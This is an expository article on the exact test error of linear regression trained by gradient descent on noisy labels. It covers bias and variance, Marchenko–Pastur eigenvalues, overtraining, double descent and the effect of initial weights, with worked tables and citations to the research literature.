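# Linear regression trained by gradient descent on noisy data: test error as a function of model size and training time

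## What is the model, and why can its test error be calculated exactly?

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of other numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Gradient descent is one way to find the weights. It starts from initial values and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared errors on a set of known examples. The test error, which is usually what matters, is the average squared error on new examples not used in the fitting. When the known answers contain random noise, a long run of gradient descent fits some of that noise as well as the underlying rule, and the test error can then rise while the error on the known examples keeps falling.

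Researchers study this problem partly because neural networks also train by gradient descent and show similar behaviour, but can rarely be analysed exactly. In *A Toy Model*, a chapter of lecture notes on neural network training, Grosse advises checking whether any puzzling behaviour in a network also happens in linear regression, where many such questions reduce to linear algebra. The reduction is unusually complete for test error, because four numbers are enough to compute the whole curve: the ratio of weights to examples, the strength of the true rule, the amount of noise and the training time.

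### A linear rule with noisy labels

The training data are n examples. Each has an input x, a vector of p numbers, and a label y, the number to predict. The entries of x are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so the inputs are isotropic: they vary equally in all directions. The labels follow a linear rule plus noise:

y = xᵀβ₀ + ε

Here β₀ is the true weight vector, xᵀβ₀ is the sum of the products of matching entries of x and β₀, and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The true weights are also random, each with mean 0 and variance r²/p, so the expected squared length of β₀ is r², the signal strength. Since the inputs have unit variance, r² is also the variance of the noiseless part of the label. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is r²/σ². At an SNR of 5, noise accounts for one sixth of the label variance.

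The fitted model has p weights, β, and predicts xᵀβ. Physicists call the true rule the teacher and the fitted model the student. The overparameterisation ratio γ = p/n is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. The student is underparameterised when γ < 1 and overparameterised when γ > 1. At γ = 1, the critical point, it has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly.

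The student always has as many weights as the teacher, which makes p a slightly odd measure of model size. An extra hidden unit in a network adds capacity without adding data, but, as Grosse points out, an extra weight in linear regression comes with an extra input, and so with more information. The usual convention is to hold r² fixed as p grows, which spreads the same total signal over more inputs. One can also keep p fixed and vary n, which changes γ without changing the teacher's rule.

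### Training error, test error, bias and variance

Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The training error is ‖y − Xβ‖²/n, where ‖·‖ denotes the length of a vector. On a new example, the label differs from the prediction by xᵀ(β₀ − β) + ε. Squaring this and averaging over new inputs and noise removes the cross term, because the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the input. Unit-variance inputs turn the remaining term into a squared length:

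test error = ‖β − β₀‖² + σ²

No choice of weights can remove σ² from the test error. The rest is the excess error, which for isotropic inputs equals the squared distance between the student's weights and the true ones. A student with all weights at zero has an expected excess error of r².

The expected excess error is exactly the sum of two terms, bias and variance. If training is repeated many times with the same inputs and the same β₀ but fresh label noise, the average of the resulting weight vectors generally falls short of β₀. The bias is the squared distance from this average to β₀, and it is the error from signal that training has not recovered. The variance is the expected squared distance from an individual weight vector to the average, and it is the error from label noise that training has fitted.

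### Gradient descent, gradient flow and ridge regression

Gradient descent minimizes half the training error, ‖y − Xβ‖²/2n. The weights β start at zero, and each step adds ηXᵀ(y − Xβ)/n to them, where η is the step size. The vector y − Xβ contains the current prediction errors on the training examples. Multiplying it by Xᵀ/n measures how strongly each input correlates with those errors, so the weight on an input increases if the input tends to be large where the prediction is too low.

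Now let the steps shrink towards zero and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by η. The sequence of steps becomes a smooth path, gradient flow:

dβ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xβ)/n, with β = 0 at t = 0

This is the starting point of *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019), the source of most of the notation. The paper shows that for any fixed training time, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow shrinks in proportion to the step size once the steps are small enough.

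Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small batch instead of all n. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, argue that the full-batch equation still describes it reasonably well if the learning rate is small and training passes over the same examples many times. The repetition is essential because, if every step used a fresh example, the weights could not fit the noise in a fixed sample, and overtraining, a rise in test error as training continues past the point where that error is lowest, could not occur.

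With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient flow from zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution, because every update is a combination of training inputs and so never adds a component perpendicular to all of them. Ridge regression explicitly penalises the length of the weight vector. It minimises ‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖², and its solution is (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ gives a shorter weight vector, and as λ falls to zero, the ridge solution approaches the same minimum-norm solution.

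### Why the directions separate

In the gradient flow equation, every weight affects every other, because the error on each training example depends on all p weights. Rotating the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, XᵀX/n, removes this coupling. The matrix has p perpendicular eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue s, equal to the mean square of the training inputs along that direction, which measures how much the inputs vary in that direction.

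Suppose there are two training inputs, (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Their mean square is 2 along the diagonal where both entries rise together, and 0.08 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The sample's mean square is therefore 25 times as large along the first diagonal, though the process that generates the data may well vary equally along both.

Let b be the component of β along one eigenvector, and b₀ the component of β₀ along the same eigenvector. Substituting the rule for the labels into gradient flow gives

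db/dt = s(b₀ − b) + e

where e is a constant contribution from the label noise, with variance sσ²/n. No other direction appears in the equation. It is a linear equation in one unknown, and its solution is an exponential approach to a final value with time constant 1/s. In the two-example case, learning along the weak direction takes 25 times as long as along the strong one. If s = 0, both terms vanish and b stays at zero however long training lasts; Advani and Saxe call the set of such directions the frozen subspace.

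A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so the excess error is the sum of (b − b₀)² over all directions. We can therefore calculate it by solving p separate one-variable equations and adding up the squared differences. Averaging over the noise and the true weights gives an expression that depends only on r², σ², n, p, t and the eigenvalues. This expression is exact for any training inputs and at any size.

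The argument needs both the squared loss and the linear model. Squared loss makes the gradient proportional to the errors, and a linear model makes the errors a linear function of the weights. Stacking several linear layers breaks the separation between directions, even though the network still computes a linear function of its input. Advani and Saxe show that, when the initial weights are small, the speed of learning in every direction then contains a common factor that changes during training.

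### Why the eigenvalues are predictable

The eigenvalues still depend on which inputs happened to land in the sample. Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, takes care of this. As n and p grow with γ fixed, the distribution of the eigenvalues settles on a definite curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which for isotropic inputs depends only on γ. The nonzero eigenvalues lie between s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)², with density

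√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs)

At γ = 1/2, the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.91. At γ = 1, the range extends down to zero, and the directions with very small eigenvalues cause test error to peak when the numbers of parameters and samples are equal. If γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

This law lets us replace the sum over directions with an integral that does not depend on the particular sample. In the limit of large n and p, all random draws of the data therefore give the same test error curve. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020), the journal version of the 2017 paper, calls this property "self-averaging".

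The limit is a good guide even at modest sizes. In *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, Sollich calculated the leading correction for finite p in a fully trained student. The limiting formula is accurate when p is well above a critical size, which is below 5 whenever γ is under about 0.58 or over 1.25. His bound on the critical size grows closer to γ = 1, so more weights may be necessary there, but his general conclusion was that a few tens or hundreds suffice. Advani and Saxe compared theory and simulation throughout training with p = 300, an SNR of 5 and γ set to 1/2, 1 and 2, and found excellent agreement in all three cases. Ali and colleagues repeated their experiments with two kinds of non-Gaussian input, coin flips and a heavy-tailed distribution, and got broadly similar results.

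### Two sets of symbols

Advani and Saxe give each input entry variance 1/p instead of 1, and they use α for the ratio of samples to parameters, which is the inverse of the ratio used here. The physics papers of the 1990s define α the same way.

| Quantity | Notation based on Ali and colleagues | Advani and Saxe |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | n | P |
| Parameters | p | N |
| Ratio | γ = p/n | α = P/N = 1/γ |
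| Signal strength | r² | σ_w² |
| Noise variance | σ² | σ_ε² |
| Eigenvalue | s | λ = s/γ |
| Training time | t | t/τ, equal to γt |

The SNR is the same in both. The letters λ and α are easy to confuse. Advani and Saxe use λ for an eigenvalue, while Ali and colleagues use it for the ridge penalty and use α for SNR/γ.

### Origins

Most of the ingredients for this calculation date from around 1990, when physicists began to treat a learner with many weights like a material with many atoms, computing averages that become exact as the number of weights grows. In *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) worked out the eigenvalue distribution to find how long training takes. Their companion paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, reports that the learning time diverges when the number of samples equals the number of weights. Measured in presentations of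 single examples, the learning time is shortest at about 5.8 samples per weight in theory and between 4 and 5 in simulation. They also recommended subtracting the mean from every input, because a nonzero mean creates one huge eigenvalue that forces small steps.

Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, tracked the test error of a linear perceptron (a linear model with one output) throughout training, whereas previous work had considered only the final state. The labels were free of errors, and noise entered through the weight updates. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, Krogh and Hertz (1992) added noisy labels (an "erroneous teacher") and found that the test error starts to rise after a finite training time. Weight decay, also called the ridge penalty, suppressed this rise when its strength matched the noise variance.

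The central calculation was largely done by 1992. Advani and Saxe returned to it in 2017 to ask why very large neural networks predict well from limited data, and checked the linear results against simulations of nonlinear networks. Ali and colleagues wanted to compare early stopping with ridge regression. They trace early stopping to Strand's 1974 work on inverse problems and Morgan and Bourlard's 1989 experiments with neural networks.

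Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name "double descent" for test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, published in a journal in 2019. They suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked this shape because classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features, and because regularisation flattens the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) disputed this history in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. They wrote that Vallet and colleagues had shown the curve experimentally in 1989 for minimum-norm linear regression, that Opper and colleagues had given a first theoretical result in 1990, and that Duin had plotted similar curves for real data in 2000. They acknowledged that Belkin and colleagues went well beyond linear regression, finding double descent in two-layer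 neural networks and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

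## How does test error change as training goes on?

Each direction of the rotated problem obeys its own equation, so the test error curve comes from solving that equation for each direction and adding up the results. Part of each solution is the signal that training has not yet recovered, which shrinks with time, and the rest is the label noise that the weights have absorbed, which grows.

### Solving one direction

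Let v be a unit eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue s. The student's component along v is b = vᵀβ, and the teacher's is b₀ = vᵀβ₀. Gradient flow gives db/dt = s(b₀ − b) + e. The noise constant is e = vᵀXᵀε/n, where ε now stands for the vector of all n label errors. Its variance is σ²vᵀXᵀXv/n², which equals σ²s/n because vᵀXᵀXv = ns.

When s is positive, the right-hand side can be rewritten as s(b₀ + e/s − b). The student's component therefore moves towards b₀ + e/s, the true value plus an error due to noise. Starting from zero, it follows

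b(t) = (1 − exp(−ts)) (b₀ + e/s)

and its distance from the truth is

b₀ − b(t) = exp(−ts) b₀ − (1 − exp(−ts)) e/s

The missing signal decays as exp(−ts), while the fitted noise grows as 1 − exp(−ts) towards its final size, e/s. Both change at the same rate, so when training has recovered 90% of the signal in a direction, it has also fitted 90% of the noise it will ever fit there.

As an example, let s = 0.1, b₀ = 0.3 and e/s = 0.3. The student's component approaches 0.6, twice the true value. It reaches the true value of 0.3 at t = 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9, and training beyond that point is overtraining. If e/s were −0.3, the noise would cancel the signal and the component would stay at zero.

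Averaging over many draws of the noise and the true weights removes this dependence on luck. The cross term in the square vanishes because b₀ and e are independent with mean 0, which leaves

average of (b₀ − b)² = (r²/p) exp(−2ts) + (σ²/n) (1 − exp(−ts))²/s

The noise term has s in the denominator because the data contain little information about the weight along a weak direction. The noise in e has a standard deviation proportional to √s. The final error is e/s, so the noise in it has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√s.

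With 100 examples, 50 weights, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, every direction starts with an average squared error of r²/p = 0.1. The table compares a weak direction, s = 0.1, with a strong one, s = 2.

| Time t | Missing signal, s = 0.1 | Fitted noise, s = 0.1 | Total, s = 0.1 | Total, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
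| 20 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

Training has nearly converged in the strong direction at t = 1, and fitting noise there never adds much error. In the weak direction, the error first halves and then rises back to its initial value, so fully trained weights are, on average, no closer to the true weights in that direction than weights of zero.

### The excess error for one data set

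Adding up the p directions gives the expected excess error:

excess error = (r²/p) Σ exp(−2ts) + (σ²/n) Σ (1 − exp(−ts))²/s

Each sum runs over all p eigenvalues, and the second term counts as zero where s = 0. The first sum is the bias and the second is the variance. The test error is their total plus σ².

Ali and colleagues prove this formula for any training inputs. The label noise must have mean 0, variance σ² on every example and no correlation between examples, but it need not be Gaussian. The true weights need only have mean 0, equal variances and no correlation with one another. If β₀ is fixed instead of random, the formula still holds with (vᵀβ₀)² in place of r²/p in each term of the first sum. With Gaussian inputs, this replacement is unnecessary in the limit of large n and p, because the eigenvectors then point in random directions and every fixed β₀ of a given length gives the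 same error. The test inputs must be isotropic, because otherwise the squared distance between weight vectors is the wrong measure of error.

Advani and Saxe also let the student start from random weights. If these weights are independent of the teacher's and have an expected squared length of r₀², the student starts farther from the truth, and r² + r₀² replaces r² in the bias. The extra error decays with time in most directions but remains in the frozen directions, where s = 0. This is why it helps to start at or near zero when there are more weights than examples.

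If the labels contain no noise, only the first sum remains, and none of its terms can increase. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) prove without eigenvectors that the test error cannot rise in this case, by showing that it falls at a rate equal to twice the mean squared training error. So in this model every rise in test error comes from fitting label noise. The argument relies on the symmetry of XᵀX/n, and they show that it can fail when a fixed random layer transforms the inputs first.

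### From a sum to an integral

The sums still require the eigenvalues of a particular data set. When n and p are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law (1967) gives the distribution of these eigenvalues. It has density f(s) between the edges s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)². When γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n examples can span at most n of the p directions. At γ = 2, half the eigenvalues are zero and the others lie between 0.17 and 5.83.

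The distribution of eigenvalues always has mean 1, the true variance of every input, and its variance is γ. The spread comes entirely from the finite sample. With far more examples than weights, γ is close to 0 and all eigenvalues are close to 1. As γ grows, the sample variance falls far below 1 in some directions and rises far above 1 in others.

To use the law, write F for the full distribution, including any mass at zero. An average over the p eigenvalues, (1/p)Σ, becomes an integral over F. The noise sum has σ²/n in front instead of 1/p, so it picks up a factor p/n = γ. The result is the central formula:

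excess error at time t = ∫ [r² exp(−2ts) + σ²γ (1 − exp(−ts))²/s] dF(s)

Ali and colleagues prove that, at each fixed time t, the excess error converges to this integral for almost every sequence of growing data sets. They assume that the entries of X are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that p/n tends to a positive constant γ. Given the Marchenko–Pastur law, the proof takes only a few lines, because both functions inside the integral are continuous and bounded in s. The noise function is bounded only for finite t: it never exceeds about 0.41t, but as t grows it approaches 1/s, which is unbounded near zero.

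The replacement is still a standard tool. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses it to reduce matrix traces to one-dimensional integrals for linear classifiers that must also memorise randomly labelled facts.

### Where the density comes from

The density can be derived from the training dynamics themselves. Let

g(t) = ∫ exp(−ts) dF(s)

be the average, over all directions, of the fraction of signal still missing at time t. Its Laplace transform is

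m(z) = ∫ exp(−zt) g(t) dt = ∫ dF(s)/(s + z)

with the first integral running over all t from zero upwards. The same quantity appears throughout the theory of ridge regression, with the penalty λ in place of z. *What causes the test error?* (2020) calls it the first resolvent moment of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Bordelon and Pehlevan find m by the cavity method, a technique from physics that adds one more component to a very large system and asks how it fits in. They first add one weight. It changes each of the n training errors only slightly, but those small changes together act back on the new weight. They then add one training example, whose error feeds back on itself through the p weights in the same way. In a large model the added weight and the added example are statistically no different from the others, so their behaviour must match the average. This condition gives two equations:

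m = 1/(z + q) and q = 1/(1 + γm)

Here q is the average response of a training error to a small disturbance, once the weights have reacted to it. Substituting one equation into the other leaves a quadratic:

γzm² + (z + 1 − γ)m − 1 = 0

In its solution, set z = −s. The expression under the square root becomes (s − s₋)(s − s₊), which is negative exactly when s lies between the two edges. There m has an imaginary part, and dividing its size by π gives f(s). (The density that Bordelon and Pehlevan print lacks the factor 1/γ, although their solution for m contains it.)

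Once g is known, the entire test error curve can be computed from it without integrating over the eigenvalues again. The bias is r²g(2t), and differentiating the noise term shows that the variance grows at the rate 2σ²γ(g(t) − g(2t)). As a function of time, g depends only on γ.

Bordelon and Pehlevan define bias by averaging the weights over fresh inputs as well as fresh noise, which makes it r²g(t)² instead of the r²g(2t) used here. Their bias is never larger than the one here, and their variance is larger by the amount their bias is smaller, so the total is the same.

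### The shape of the curve

At very early times the exponentials are almost straight lines, and since the mean eigenvalue is 1, the formula reduces to

excess error ≈ r²(1 − 2t) + σ²γt²

At the start of training, the signal term falls in proportion to t, while the noise term grows as t². Training therefore reduces the test error at first, however noisy the labels are, as long as there is some signal.

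Later in training, noise does the most damage in directions with small eigenvalues, because the noise function (1 − exp(−ts))²/s is largest at s ≈ 1.26/t, which falls towards zero as t grows. Directions with much larger eigenvalues have already been learned and amplify noise less, while those with much smaller eigenvalues have barely begun to be learned. Advani and Saxe point out that the smallest nonzero eigenvalues cause the worst overfitting and are also the last to be learned, so a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue protects against overtraining.

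Integrating numerically for γ = 1/2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1 gives the following curve, with the training error alongside for comparison.

| Time t | Bias | Variance | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 1.97 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

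Between t = 5 and t = 20, the training error falls by 0.05 while the test error rises by 0.18. Someone tracking only the training error would see slow progress and no sign that the model was getting worse.

How long the curve takes to settle depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The corresponding time constant is 1/(1 − √γ)², which is about 12 at γ = 1/2 and about 380 at γ = 0.9. Krogh and Hertz found this slowdown in their solution for noiseless labels and compared it to the critical slowing down of physical systems near a phase transition. At γ = 1 the eigenvalues extend to zero, so there is no longest time constant. The missing signal then decays as 1/√t, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as long. When γ is close but not equal to 1, the decay follows the same power law at first and becomes exponential only after the longest time constant has passed.

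### Training error and memorisation

The training error has a simpler derivation, because it does not matter whether an error comes from signal or noise. Write ρ = y − Xβ for the vector of n training errors. Multiplying the gradient flow equation by −X gives

dρ/dt = −(XXᵀ/n) ρ

The matrix XXᵀ/n has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX/n. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s therefore decays as exp(−ts), and its square decays as exp(−2ts).

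At the start of training β = 0, so the errors are the labels themselves. Along that eigenvector, the expected square of the label vector is nsr²/p from the signal plus σ² from the noise. If there are more examples than weights, a further n − p directions remain that no choice of weights can affect. These contain only noise, and their contribution stays constant. Adding everything up, dividing by n and taking the large-size limit gives

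training error at time t = ∫ (r²s + γσ²) exp(−2ts) dF(s) + σ² max(0, 1 − γ)

where the integral covers nonzero eigenvalues only. At t = 0 this equals r² + σ², the variance of the labels, as it should. At long times it approaches σ²(1 − γ) for an underparameterised student and zero for an overparameterised one.

The integral for training error should cover only the nonzero eigenvalues. Advani and Saxe write it over their full distribution, which includes the mass at zero when γ > 1. Taken literally, their expression gives a permanent training error of (γ − 1)σ², although they correctly state that the error goes to zero as the student memorises each example.

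The formula also shows how much longer it takes to memorise noisier labels. When γ exceeds 1, the slowest part of the training error decays as exp(−2s₋t), where s₋ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Up to a constant, Advani and Saxe estimate the time needed to reach a small training error δ as

t ≈ (1/2s₋) log((s₋r² + γσ²)/δ)

The noise variance appears only inside the logarithm. It affects how large the errors are at the start, but the rates at which they shrink depend only on the inputs.

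At γ = 2, s₋ is about 0.17. Multiplying the noise variance by ten raises the training error at any moment by at most a factor of ten. Every part of that error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2s₋t), so an extra ln 10/(2s₋) ≈ 6.7 units of time are always enough to reach the same target error, however small. But the variance term in the test error becomes ten times as large at every time. Advani and Saxe suggest that this logarithmic growth in training time may help explain why, in other researchers' experiments, neural networks took only slightly longer to memorise noisy labels than clean ones.

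### Finite steps

Real gradient descent takes steps of finite size η. Ali and colleagues apply a standard result on the numerical solution of differential equations to limit the resulting discrepancy. If η is less than 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, then at every step up to the Kth the distance between the gradient descent weights and the gradient flow weights at the matching time is at most

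(η‖Xᵀy‖/2n) (exp(Kη s_max) − 1)

This bound is extremely loose for long training, because it grows exponentially with time while both methods converge to the same weights. At γ = 1/2, s_max is about 2.91. With η = 0.001 and a total time of 5, the bound is over a thousand times ‖Xᵀy‖/n, the length of the initial gradient.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the final value in a direction with eigenvalue s by 1 − ηs, so after k steps the factor is (1 − ηs)ᵏ. Replacing exp(−ts) with this factor makes the formulas for both test and training error exact for gradient descent. For small steps, the two factors differ by at most about 0.27η/t at time t = kη, whatever the eigenvalue, which is 0.00005 in the same example. Gradient flow is therefore a much better approximation than the general bound guarantees, at least when the step size is well below 1/s_max.

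### Checks against simulation

Advani and Saxe tested the complete calculation by training students with 300 weights on random data. The inputs, noise and teacher weights were Gaussian, and the students started at zero. For each value of γ, Advani and Saxe ran 20 trials and plotted a band two standard deviations either side of the average. The simulations closely matched the calculation for training error as well as test error, even at γ = 1, where small eigenvalues make individual runs vary most.

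Ali and colleagues compared the exact sum for a random set of inputs with the Marchenko–Pastur integral, using n = 500, p = 1,000 and r² = σ² = 1. They computed both at 200 training times, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.001 to 1,024, and the two curves were indistinguishable on their plot. Both curves came from formulas and no student was trained, so the comparison tests only the step from the sum to the integral, though over a very wide range of times.

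Bordelon and Pehlevan also found close agreement between their version of the theory and experiments with 1,000 weights. All these simulations used data generated by the linear model itself, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the model describes real data.

The assumption about inputs mattered most for heavy-tailed inputs. When Ali and colleagues drew inputs from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the finite-size curves approached their limits noticeably more slowly. The limits were the same, because the theorem requires only a finite variance.

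## What does training to convergence give with fewer or more parameters than samples?

Once every weight that can change has converged, the excess error depends only on γ, r² and σ², not on training time. The formula is different for students with fewer weights than examples and students with more.

### Taking t to infinity

At time t the excess error is

∫ [r² exp(−2ts) + σ²γ (1 − exp(−ts))²/s] dF(s)

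As t grows, exp(−2ts) falls to zero for every positive eigenvalue s but stays at 1 where s = 0. The bias therefore tends to r² times the fraction of eigenvalues that are zero. This fraction is 0 when γ < 1 and 1 − 1/γ when γ > 1.

The variance tends to σ²γ times the average of 1/s over the eigenvalues s, where zero eigenvalues contribute 0. When γ < 1, this average is m(0), where m(z) is the average of 1/(s + z) over all the eigenvalues, as in the previous section. Setting z = 0 in the quadratic for m, γzm² + (z + 1 − γ)m − 1 = 0, gives (1 − γ)m = 1, so the average is 1/(1 − γ) and the variance tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ).

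Above γ = 1, a symmetry gives the answer. The variance equals σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. Transposing X leaves these eigenvalues unchanged but swaps n and p, which turns γ into 1/γ. The variance at γ is therefore the same as the variance at 1/γ, namely σ²/(γ − 1). Altogether:

excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

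*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error approaches these values for almost every sequence of growing data sets. The proof covers any true weight vector of squared length r², but it requires inputs with a finite moment of order slightly above four. At a fixed training time, finite variance is enough.

For Gaussian inputs, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) show in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that the exact expected variance at finite n and p is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2 and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2. They credit the first expression to Breiman and Freedman (1983). With 100 examples and 50 weights, the exact variance is 1.02σ², compared with σ² in the limit. With 90 weights, it is 10σ², compared with 9σ². The next section explains why both branches diverge at γ = 1.

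### Fewer weights than samples

When p < n, a single weight vector minimises the training error. It is the ordinary least squares solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and substituting the rule for the labels turns it into

β₀ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

These weights are the true weights plus fitted noise, so the bias is zero and the excess error does not depend on the signal strength.

If every eigenvalue were 1, each weight would have an error variance of σ²/n, and the variances of the p weights would sum to σ²γ. The remaining factor, 1/(1 − γ), comes from the spread of the eigenvalues, because directions in which the sample varies too little increase the total variance more than the other directions reduce it. This factor is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

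The test error converges to σ²/(1 − γ), while the training error converges to σ²(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the test error is 100 times the training error.

### More weights than samples

When p > n, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Every other exact fit equals this one plus a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, so it has a larger norm by Pythagoras's theorem. Hastie and colleagues note that this convergence also holds for finite step sizes η up to 1/s_max.

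Suppose the student has two weights and one training example. The true weights are (2, 0), the input is (1, 1) and the label is 2, with no noise. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, and the shortest such vector is (1, 1), the projection of the true weights onto the input. The rest of the true vector, (1, −1), has no effect on the label, so the student cannot learn it. If noise raises the label to 3, the student converges to (1.5, 1.5), so the noise adds (0.5, 0.5) to its weights.

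In general, n training inputs span n of the p directions. The inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average their span contains a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of β₀. The student recovers this part of β₀, with some error from noise. The rest, r²(1 − 1/γ), is the bias, which grows with p because the same n inputs span a smaller fraction of the directions.

The variance falls as p grows, even though the student fits all the label noise at every γ above 1. To fit the noise in one label without changing the other training predictions, the weights must move along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. If this part has length L, fitting a label error of size ε takes a move of length ε/L. On average, L² equals p − n + 1, the number of directions the other n − 1 inputs leave free. With 100 Gaussian examples, L² averages 11 for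 110 weights and 901 for 1,000. The variance is the sum of the squared moves for all the examples, so it drops from about 11σ² to 0.11σ².

The whole weight vector also becomes shorter as γ grows. Hastie and colleagues show that its squared length tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, this limit is 14.5 at γ = 1.1, 3.5 at γ = 2 and 0.61 at γ = 10.

Researchers call this shrinkage implicit regularisation, because the training objective has no penalty on large weights. Han and Xu (2026) prove in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* that the minimum-norm solution has nearly the same distribution as a ridge estimate with a positive penalty in a simpler problem, where one observes the true weights directly with added Gaussian noise. For isotropic inputs, their equation gives a penalty of γ − 1, so each fitted weight behaves like the true weight plus noise, all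 divided by γ.

### Reading the error curve

The following values are for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. A student that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

Close to the critical point, on either side, fully trained weights do worse than no training. Below the critical point, the student beats a prediction of zero only if γ < SNR/(SNR + 1), which is 0.83 here. Above it, the student does so only if γ > SNR/(SNR − 1), which is 1.25.

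The overparameterised branch has a minimum where the rising bias and the falling variance change at equal rates. Setting its derivative to zero gives r²/γ² = σ²/(γ − 1)², and taking square roots gives

γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1)

At an SNR of 5, the minimum is at γ = 1.81. The excess error there is σ²(2√SNR − 1), or 3.47σ². As the SNR rises, the minimum moves towards γ = 1, because spreading the noise over more parameters reduces the error less when there is little noise, and missing signal increases it more.

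The minimum exists only if the SNR exceeds 1. Otherwise the variance falls faster than the bias rises at every γ above 1, so the error decreases towards r² without reaching it. With that much noise, no overparameterised student trained to convergence has a lower error than predicting zero.

In either case, the test error has its global minimum in the underparameterised regime, where it approaches zero as γ does, because the number of examples per weight grows without limit. The error does fall a second time in the overparameterised regime, but in this model it never gets as low as that minimum. At an SNR of 5, any student with γ below about 0.78 has a lower error than the best overparameterised one.

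### Initial weights that training cannot change

These results assume that the weights start at zero. Random starting weights, independent of the teacher's and with expected squared length r₀², add an error that never fades in the p − n frozen directions that exist when γ > 1. The converged error there is then:

excess error = (r² + r₀²)(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

In the two-weight example, training can only add multiples of (1, 1). A student that starts at (−1, 1) therefore converges to (0, 2), which fits the training label perfectly but is twice as far from the truth as (1, 1). Starting at (1, −1) would have given exactly the right answer, but the training data don't show which start is better, and starting weights chosen independently of the truth increase the error on average.

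Starting weights don't have to be large to raise the error noticeably. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, starting weights with the same norm as the teacher's (r₀² = 5) raise the error from 3.5 to 6.0 at γ = 2 and from 4.6 to 9.1 at γ = 10. The trained student then does worse than always predicting zero at every γ above 1. Early stopping cannot remove this error, because the components of the weights that cause it never change during training. Below γ = 1 no direction is frozen, so training for long enough removes the effect of the starting weights.

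Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018), in *Minnorm training*, observed the same harm in deeper linear networks. They trained three-layer networks with 300 hidden units on 150 examples at an SNR of 5. With ordinary gradient descent, the final test error grew with the scale of the initial weights. Manually removing the weights in the frozen directions lowered this error, as did their own training method, which shrinks the weights while still requiring an exact fit. With that method, the final error did not depend on the initial scale. In deep linear networks, the larger initial weights that were standard practice for fast training therefore also reduce accuracy.

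### More samples can increase the error

Adding samples while keeping p fixed also moves a student along the curve. If the student starts with far fewer samples than weights, γ starts large and falls through 1, and the student's error can rise along the way.

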